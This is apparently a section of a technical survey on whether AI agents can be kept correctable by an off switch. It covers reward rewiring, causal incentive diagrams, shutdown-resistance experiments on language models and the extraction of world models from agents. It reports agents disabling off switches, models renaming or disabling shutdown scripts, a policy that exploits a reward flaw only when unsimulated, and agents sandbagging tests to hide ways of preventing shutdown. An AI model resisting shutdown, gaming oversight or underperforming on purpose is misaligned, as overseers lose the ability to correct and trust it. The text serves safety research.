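The proof relies mainly on the agent's ability to rewire its reward to a constant. If the largest genuine reward is 1 and each step counts for 90% of the one before, an agent that doesn't rewire its reward can collect at most 10 in total. Rewiring it to a constant 2.1 per step yields 21, so the agent does that instead of its task.

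The result concerns a reward function across a class of environments, so the same function might still be safe in an environment where the agent cannot rewire anything. It also assumes that the agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. An agent that instead judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing by replacing that function.

Nayebi's alternative keeps five objectives separate, but the agent still maximises a weighted sum of them over time. For the same reason, it would have an incentive to replace this sum with a large constant. The design therefore needs an environment in which the agent cannot change its objectives, and Nayebi proposes to hard-wire them.

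A second result concerns checking. No algorithm can take an arbitrary agent and environment and always decide correctly whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility there. The proof uses an agent that runs some other program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. An algorithm that could classify every such agent could also tell whether any given program finishes, which is the halting problem, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm solves it. (Here "halting" has nothing to do with an off switch.)

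The environment in this proof does nothing, so complete knowledge of it would not help. But the result rules out only a checker that works for every agent. The three-action planner is easy to check, and a designer can write an agent in a form that allows a proof. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to such agents.

Nayebi therefore turns to a fixed number of steps, and wrongly claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether an agent is safe over that period. Nayebi defines "safe" as having a probability of exactly zero of a violation. But the test in the proof simulates the agent many times and accepts it if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4, so an agent that disabled its switch in 10% of runs would usually pass.

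A lower threshold would not repair the proof. An agent could guess a 100-digit password at random and disable its switch only if the guess is right, and no feasible number of simulations could distinguish the chance of this from zero. A fast test for whether the chance is exactly zero would also reveal whether any given logical formula has a solution, since an agent could guess a solution at random and disable its switch only if the guess worked. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method for this exists.

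Many simulated runs without a violation support a weaker claim, an upper limit on how often violations are likely to occur. That limit applies to the simulated operator and surroundings, so it also describes an agent together with an environment.

### Training can produce different agents from the same reward

Most current agents are trained, and the reward used in training does not fully determine what they learn. An earlier section described Langlois and Everitt's theory for agents whose actions a supervisor can override. The two researchers also tested four learning methods in small simulated worlds.

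Two of the methods are versions of Sarsa, which estimates an action's value by adding its reward to the estimated value of the next action. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action chosen by the agent's own policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the one carried out after any override. The other two methods are Q-learning and evolution strategies.

In one world, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking it makes the agent's later actions partly random.

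A third world tests how agents respond to imperfect oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In either task, it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

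| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under oversight | Average reward under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, exploits only there | 2.7 |

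(The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other task.)

The two versions of Sarsa differ in one step of the training code, but one learned to disable the switch and the other did not. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated, however. The methods that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignore anything that changes an action after they choose it.

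Evolution strategies learned a policy that behaved well when the supervisor simulated it and exploited the flaw outside the simulation. Testing this policy on one specified input, the simulated task, would have revealed no problem. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

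### Finding out what a system is trying to influence

If neither the code nor the reward shows what a trained system is aiming at, a tester can experiment on the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

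Their method changes how one variable depends on others, lets the system adapt, and looks for a change in its policy. For the button, this might take two experiments:

1. The tester changes the environment so that blocking no longer affects the button, then retrains the agent. The ordinary agent in the running example now leaves the button alone, since blocking would earn 6 and leaving earns 7. Its earlier choice therefore depended on what blocking did to the button.
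2. The tester changes the task so that a press no longer interrupts it, and again varies what blocking does. The agent now always leaves the button alone. It cared about the button only as a means to finishing the task.

A path-specific agent would pass the first experiment without changing its policy, because it scores 6 for blocking in either environment.

The method requires retraining. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. For the same reason, they usually count a training process as an agent but not the frozen policy it produces. By this definition, a tester who examines only the finished program is usually not examining the agent.

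The experiments can also correct a diagram that divides a system in the wrong place. Some learning systems combine a critic, which estimates the reward each action will bring, with an actor, which chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is accuracy. A plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent has no path from its decision through the environment to its utility, so by the graphical test there is no control incentive on the environment. But the actor and critic together choose actions for their effects on the environment, and a diagram that treats the whole system as one agent shows this incentive.

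Even a diagram with the right agent can be ambiguous. For example, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, as described earlier. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. The original diagram does not show this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if changing how one variable works does not change how any other works, apart from the agent's decisions.

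The results also depend on which variables the tester includes. If the tester left the task's payoff out of the running example, the procedure would classify the button as something the agent values for its own sake. The proof that the procedure finds the right diagram also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, but real training may not produce such agents.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does not require retraining. It is based on how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function. For each attainable expected utility, one finds the most random policy that attains it, then chooses from these policies the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is that policy's gain in average log probability over a uniform guess. If a mouse can move in two directions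 and moves towards cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, while a mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. In the running example, suppose the utility function rewards only the absence of a press. A program that always chooses "block" from the three actions gets the highest possible score, about 1.10, if blocking works. The same program scores 0 if the button is behind a locked door. A program that always provokes presses also scores 1.10, because avoiding a goal is as informative as pursuing it under this measure.

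The two approaches disagree about this program. Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent, because it would keep blocking after any change to the environment, but its actions are what one would predict from an agent that wanted no presses. The score also counts side effects. An agent that chose the faster method from the section on residual influence would score above zero for preventing presses, even if it cared only about speed. A tester could detect this by comparing how well each goal predicts the agent's choice, since speed would predict it better.

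### Shutdown tests on language models

Even the first claim, about the halt routine, is hard to check for a language model. The press signal is usually a sentence in a prompt, and the model's response to it can depend on the rest of the prompt. Testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts.

Grok 4's resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the wording of its instructions in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, in which asking for the next maths problem triggered a shutdown. According to Thorstad, its resistance rate was still 72% when it was simply told to comply, and only fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

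Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran 1,000 times with each prompt.

| What the model was told at the start | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Only to do the maths task | 7% |
| Also that a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| Also that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

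The model was the same in every row. Anything other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure. In many of the first-row failures, the model tried to submit answers early or save results. In some second-row runs, it tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to execute. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never resisted under the last two prompts, and all three models complied whenever the shutdown message came after they had finished the task.

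Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive, but does not claim that its prompts would work in other settings. One reader objected that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction, which would outweigh the reason to resist without removing it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations well, partly because the model often raised the possibility that it was facing a puzzle. In 89% of the failures in the second row, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

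In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani and colleagues made a broader comparison, using tests drawn from SWE-bench (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench (working at a command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of real developers). Models could check the signature on a shutdown request in the main tests, but not in a smaller set of earlier tests, which did not use SWE-chat. The researchers also planted false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks.

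| Model | Failed to stop, SWE-bench, with signature | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, with signature | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
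| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Every model's rate of obedience varies across these settings. Fable 5 always stopped on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature, but failed to stop in almost a quarter of the tests when it could not. On SWE-chat, which the table leaves out, Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of tests and no other model in more than 1.8%. The timing of the request also matters. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

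The planted requests show that the right response also depends on the environment. Stopping is correct if the operator sent the request and a failure if an attacker hid it in a file, even when the wording is identical. A signature lets a program check part of this difference from its input, so a designer can reasonably ask for a program that halts on every correctly signed request. But the signature shows only that someone with the operator's key sent the request, not whether the agent kept the operator from sending one sooner.

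## What the world model has to get right

Finding out whether an agent kept its operator from asking it to halt requires a causal model of the operator, the button and everything else that connects the agent's actions to a request. The model needs the right variables and arrows. For a path-specific objective, which scores each action as if the button behaved as it would under a default action, the model's counterfactuals must also be right.

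### What counts as a press

An operator might press a button, shout at the robot or have someone cut its power. Designers have to decide which of these events count as presses of the off switch in their objective.

Suppose the designers model only the button and use a path-specific objective with "leave" as the default, so the agent plans as if the chance of a press is 30% whatever it does. But people worried about the robot also phone the building manager. When nobody has pressed the button, such a call leads to a power cut 20% of the time. The agent has learned about the calls and can block them, which lowers its utility by 1.

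| Action | Objective covers only the button | Objective also covers the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Let the calls through | 0.70 × 0.80 × 10 = 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Block the calls | 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6.0 | 5.6 − 1 = 4.6 |

With the first objective, the agent leaves the button alone but blocks the calls, as it would whenever the chance of a power cut was above about 14%. The second objective removes the gain from blocking them, but only because the designers thought of the phone.

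A definition of a press can also be too broad. Suppose storms cut the power on a further 10% of occasions, and the agent can install a backup battery, which lowers its score by 0.2. If the designers treat every loss of power as a press, the agent gets no credit for keeping the power on. It scores 5.04 without the battery and 4.84 with it, so it doesn't install one. If they treat only deliberate power cuts as presses, the agent scores 5.4 with the battery and installs it. The battery protects the agent's work from storms, but it also prevents the building manager from stopping the robot by cutting the power.

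The variable B also needs enough detail. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each hour it works, up to 10 hours, and the operator would press the button after 2 hours. The agent can delay the press until hour 8 by distracting the operator, which reduces its reward by 0.5. If B records only whether the operator ever presses the button, it is 1 either way, so there is no control incentive on B. But the agent's total reward is 7.5 if it distracts the operator and 2 if it doesn't. The designers have to include the time of the press to detect this incentive.

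Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing the variables is one of the main practical difficulties of their method, because it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. The designers must also be able to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

### Missing arrows and common causes

If the designers leave out the arrow from the action to the button, they will find no path from the action through the button to utility and conclude that the agent has no control incentive. They will conclude this even in the running example, where the agent gains 2.5 along that path by blocking the button. They might leave out the arrow because the button is behind a locked door, forgetting that the robot sends progress messages to the person with the key.

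An unnecessary arrow is usually less dangerous than a missing one. It may lead designers to remove a harmless path from the objective and lose some performance, but it doesn't hide an incentive. Designers should therefore leave an arrow out only if they can say what prevents the influence.

A diagram can use a single arrow to represent the whole route from the action, through the messages and the operator, to the button press. But the model has to include anything that affects both the press and the agent's utility, because a structural causal model assumes that its background variables are independent.

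An earlier example shows why. Finishing the task did harm, worth −10 to the agent, on the 30% of occasions when people would press an untouched button, and was worth 10 otherwise. Designers who prevented presses and measured the average value of a finished task would get 4. If they assumed that this value was unrelated to presses, they would calculate the same value for leaving the button alone (0.70 × 4 = 2.8) as for blocking it (0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8). The true values are 7 and 3.5. The designers can correct this error by adding a variable for whether the task would do harm, with arrows to both the button and utility.

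Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams struggle to express causal relations that change. For instance, a diagram that is correct while a robot has no network connection might omit a causal path that a software update later creates.

### Why correlations are not enough

Records of what happens under different policies can't always show which arrows are missing. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this with two pairs of diagrams. In each pair, both diagrams fit the same data but imply different incentives.

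To apply the first pair to a button, suppose that people always press it if the agent leaves it alone and never do if the agent blocks it. The agent gets 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. Two models fit these facts:

- A press halts the agent, which costs it the 10. The path is D → B → U.
- The button is disconnected, and the agent gets the 10 for the movement that happens to block it. The arrows are D → B and D → U.

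Both models predict the same records whatever policy the agent follows. But if the agent blocked the button and the button still behaved as it does under "leave", the agent's utility would fall to 0 in the first model and stay at 10 in the second. Only the first model has a control incentive. To tell the two models apart, someone would have to bypass the block and press the button by hand.

The second pair concerns response incentives. In both diagrams, a warning light is on exactly when the button is down. In the first, the button turns on the light, so an agent that reacts to the light is responding to the button. In the second, a fault detector turns on the light and the light's circuit then pulls the button down, so pressing the button by hand has no effect on the light or the agent. Some older definitions of a causal influence diagram would count both diagrams in each pair as causal,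 so Everitt and colleagues use a stricter one.

### What experiments can determine

A control incentive depends on the counterfactual utility the agent would get if it blocked the button but the button behaved as it does under "leave". In the running example, two experiments are enough to calculate this utility. In the first, the agent leaves the button alone, and testers find that people press it 30% of the time. In the second, the agent blocks the button and the testers set its position themselves. The agent gets a utility of 9 with the button up and −1 with it down. The counterfactual utility is therefore 0.70 × 9 + 0.30 × (−1) = 6, as before.

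Experiments may not be enough if the action affects a variable that affects both the button and the reward. For example, the agent might choose between working silently, which is the default, and talking to the operator as it works.

- With either method, the operator is distracted half the time.
- An attentive operator presses the button 60% of the time, and a distracted one never does.
- If nobody presses the button, the agent gets 10 when the operator is attentive and 20 when the operator is distracted, because it can then skip some checks.
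- Talking adds 1 to its utility whatever happens.

Two models fit all of this. In the first, talking never changes whether the operator is distracted. In the second, talking reverses the operator's state, so an operator who would have been distracted in silence stays alert, and one who would have been alert becomes distracted. The path-specific objective in the table removes the action's effect on the button but keeps its effect on the reward through the operator's attention.

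| | Talking makes no difference | Talking reverses the operator's state |
|---|---|---|
| Real expected utility, silent | 12 | 12 |
| Real expected utility, talking | 13 | 13 |
| Path-specific score, silent | 12 | 12 |
| Path-specific score, talking | 13 | 10 |

The 10 comes from combining the presses that would follow silence with the operator's state during talking. Half the time, the operator would be attentive in silence but is distracted by talking, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4. The other half of the time, the operator would not press the button after silence but is attentive during talking, which contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. Talking itself adds the remaining 1.

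The agent should talk under the first model and stay silent under the second. No experiment can show which model is right, because both give the same results for each method, even if testers also control the operator's attention or set the button themselves.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove exactly when this problem arises in models with independent background variables. Experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is a variable W such that:

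1. a directed path made up only of kept arrows leads from the action to W;
2. another such path leads from W to the outcome;
3. a directed path from W to the outcome contains a removed arrow.

Here W is the operator's attention. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it must behave as if the agent had taken one action along one path and a different action along another. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the condition as requiring that there be no such variable, which reverses it.)

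Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In the paper's diagram, pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so experiments can't determine how well AZT would work if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

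The problem is common for path-specific objectives that cover several steps. The parts of the environment that the agent may freely use after its first action usually affect both its later rewards and the delicate variables, so they are recanting witnesses.

### Ways around the problem

The designers could remove more arrows. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that removes only arrows leaving the action. The designers could therefore protect the operator's attention as well as the button. Talking would then score 13 in both models, but the objective would no longer count any benefit to the agent's work from keeping the operator attentive.

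Another option is to settle for a less detailed answer. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) lists which combinations of counterfactuals researchers can estimate when there is a recanting witness. The list implies that they can estimate the total effect through the witness, but not how much of it also passes through the later variable. In the example, the total effect that talking has through the operator's attention is 0 in both models. In the second model, a gain of 3 through the button cancels a loss of 3 by other routes, so the total can't be used to detect the gain that the designers want to remove.

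*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives assumptions under which researchers can estimate the part of an effect that bypasses the witness. For a button, this would be the effect of an action on presses when the operator's attention stays as it would be by default. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) gives an algorithm for determining whether a given set of observations and experiments is enough to calculate a nested counterfactual.

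Farquhar and colleagues suggest making further assumptions, such as counterfactual independence. Both models in the example already have independent background variables, but *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains that these alone are not enough when there is a recanting witness. The designers could also assume that the operator's attention when the agent talks is independent of what it would have been if the agent had stayed silent. Talking would then score 11.5, so the agent would stay silent. But the designers couldn't test this assumption by experiment. In linear models, where each arrow multiplies an effect by a constant, experiments can determine path-specific effects even with a recanting witness.

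Designers can also calculate bounds on the score for talking. It is between 10 and 13, depending on how the operator's two potential states are related, and silence scores 12, so the bounds don't show which is better. If talking added 4 instead of 1, its score would be between 13 and 16, and the agent should talk whichever model was right.

In a simulator, the designers can calculate every counterfactual by replaying the same occasion with the same background values and a different action. The results depend on how the designers assumed the operator's two potential states are related. Either of the two models could be built as a simulator, and both would match every real experiment.

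An inaccurate estimate still removes the control incentive from the model used in training, but the agent may then choose an action whose advantage comes from its effect on the button. Suppose the simulator assumes that talking doesn't affect the operator, when it actually reverses the operator's state. The agent talks because it expects a score of 13. Its real expected utility is also 13, but would be only 10 if the operator pressed the button as they do when the agent is silent. Talking is therefore better than silence only because it changes when the operator presses the button.

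### Whose model it is

To predict what a planner will do, designers need to analyse the model it plans with, which may differ from their own.

In the running example, the agent might wrongly believe that blocking reduces the chance of a press only from 30% to 25%. It would then value blocking at 6.5 and leaving the button alone at 7, so it wouldn't interfere. If it later learned that the true figure after blocking is 5%, it would value blocking at 8.5 and start to block. Tests run before then would have shown no interference. The designers could still have seen the risk from their diagram, which contains the path whatever the numbers are.

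In the phone example, the agent knows about a route that the designers missed. The designers therefore need to consider what the agent might learn later as well as what it believes now. The designers may also know more than the agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that if the agent can't observe some of the variables needed to calculate a path-specific objective, designers who know those variables can still calculate it.

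Comparing the two models is harder if the agent learned its own. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes three approaches to building generalist agents. The first learns what to do directly from demonstrations, without an explicit model of the environment. The second learns a predictive model, and the third learns a model and a policy together. A learned model may predict future observations or work in a latent space, an internal representation that the system develops during training and that need not have any part corresponding to the button.

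Even if the designers find a part of the world model that represents a press of the off switch, further training may change what it represents. Suppose a feature is active when a halt signal arrives, and the designers hold it at its default value in the objective. After more training, the agent may also represent the operator's decision to stop it, which comes before the signal. If the agent predicts that an operator who has decided to stop it will also stop bringing it parts, it can gain by changing that decision. The objective then no longer covers everything the designers meant by a press.

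### Recovering a model from a capable agent

It may be possible to get a world model from the agent itself. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that some researchers doubt whether formal methods for studying incentives are practical, because these methods require causal models that are hard to learn. They prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A tester can recover this model from the agent's choices.

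The method finds the point at which a change in the environment alters the agent's best decision. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden variable is 0 or 1, and a tester wants to know how likely a 1 is. The tester forces the variable to 0 in some fraction of trials and tells the agent that fraction. If the agent switches its bet from 1 to 0 when the fraction reaches one third, the two outcomes are equally likely at that point. The original chance of a 1 is therefore 75%, since two thirds of 75% is 50%.

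The theorem doesn't yet cover an off switch, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. An action that changes the chance that the button is pressed breaks this assumption. Richens and Everitt expect they can extend the result, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. The recovered diagram may also omit weak causal links if the agent isn't optimal. The diagram that designers use to rule out an incentive could then lack a weak link from the action to the button.

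*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent must be able to pursue a range of multi-step goals. A tester gives it a choice between two incompatible goals and learns from its first action which one it thinks is easier. In the running example, the two goals might be "at most k of the next 100 blocked occasions end in a press" and "more than k do". If the true chance of a press after blocking is 5%, an optimal agent starts to prefer the first goal when k reaches 5. The tester can stop after the agent's first action, so the agent never has to block anything.

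For an event with probability P, the error in the tester's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. The table shows the largest errors for the running example when δ is 10%.

| Longest goals | Error after "leave" (true chance 30%) | Error after "block" (true chance 5%) |
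|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 22 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 101 steps | 7 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

With 101 steps, the estimates are precise enough to show that blocking the button reduces the chance of a press. With 11, the estimate could be as low as 8% for leaving the button alone and as high as 15% for blocking it, which would wrongly suggest that blocking makes a press more likely. An agent that considers only the immediate result of each action may have learned nothing about these probabilities. The relative error can also be very large for rare events, so a tester might miss an unusual way of preventing a press.

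Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem requires that the agent be able to get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks this condition, but pressing the off switch need not break it if people later restart the agent. The theorem also requires that the agent observe the environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random.

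*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also studies agents that randomise, and requires them to perform well only on average. The paper warns that when part of the environment is hidden, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on all goals up to a given length. Good performance then shows that the agent tracks differences that matter for its predictions, but not that it knows how the hidden part works. The operator's state of mind would usually be hidden.

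These methods also recover too little for some path-specific objectives. Nayebi proves that knowing exactly what follows each action is not generally enough to work out what would have happened under two different actions on the same occasion. For example, a tester could recover every probability correctly for the silent and talking methods and still not know which model was right. Learning what follows each action settles these counterfactuals only if the environment is deterministic. Richens and colleagues add that their method generally can't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, as with the button and the warning light.

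The recovered model may describe the agent's beliefs rather than the environment. The method recovers the true probabilities if the agent is actually good at achieving the goals, but if the agent is good only by the standards of its own model, the method recovers that model instead. The agent that believes blocking reduces the chance of a press to 25% would lead the tester to an estimate near 25%, and its choices alone wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong.

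### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that combines a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier uses the model to check whether an AI system meets the specification. Richens and colleagues mention the approach among several safety proposals that need an accurate model of the agent and its environment.

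They say a major obstacle to such proposals is that agents built without explicit models may improve faster than people's ability to model complex real environments. They suggest extracting the model from the agent itself, since that model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The theorems from 2025 and 2026 support this idea, but efficient methods for large systems have yet to be developed.

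This check, like a review of a planner's code, is only as reliable as the model. If a verifier's model leaves out the phone, the verifier could approve an agent that blocks calls to the building manager.

When the designers know of several models that fit their data, they can ask the verifier to check all of them. They might require that, in each model, any method the agent uses be at least as good as the default when the button behaves as it would by default. Talking to the operator passes this test in one of the two models above but fails in the other, so the verifier would reject it. If talking added 4 instead of 1, it would pass in both. Checking every model protects against uncertainty about which listed model is correct, but not against a route that all of them omit.

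Extracting the model from the agent might reveal routes that the designers had missed, but the method relies on the agent doing its best on the test goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent performs badly for another reason, such as poor planning. An agent that wanted to hide a way of preventing presses could also fail the test goals on purpose.
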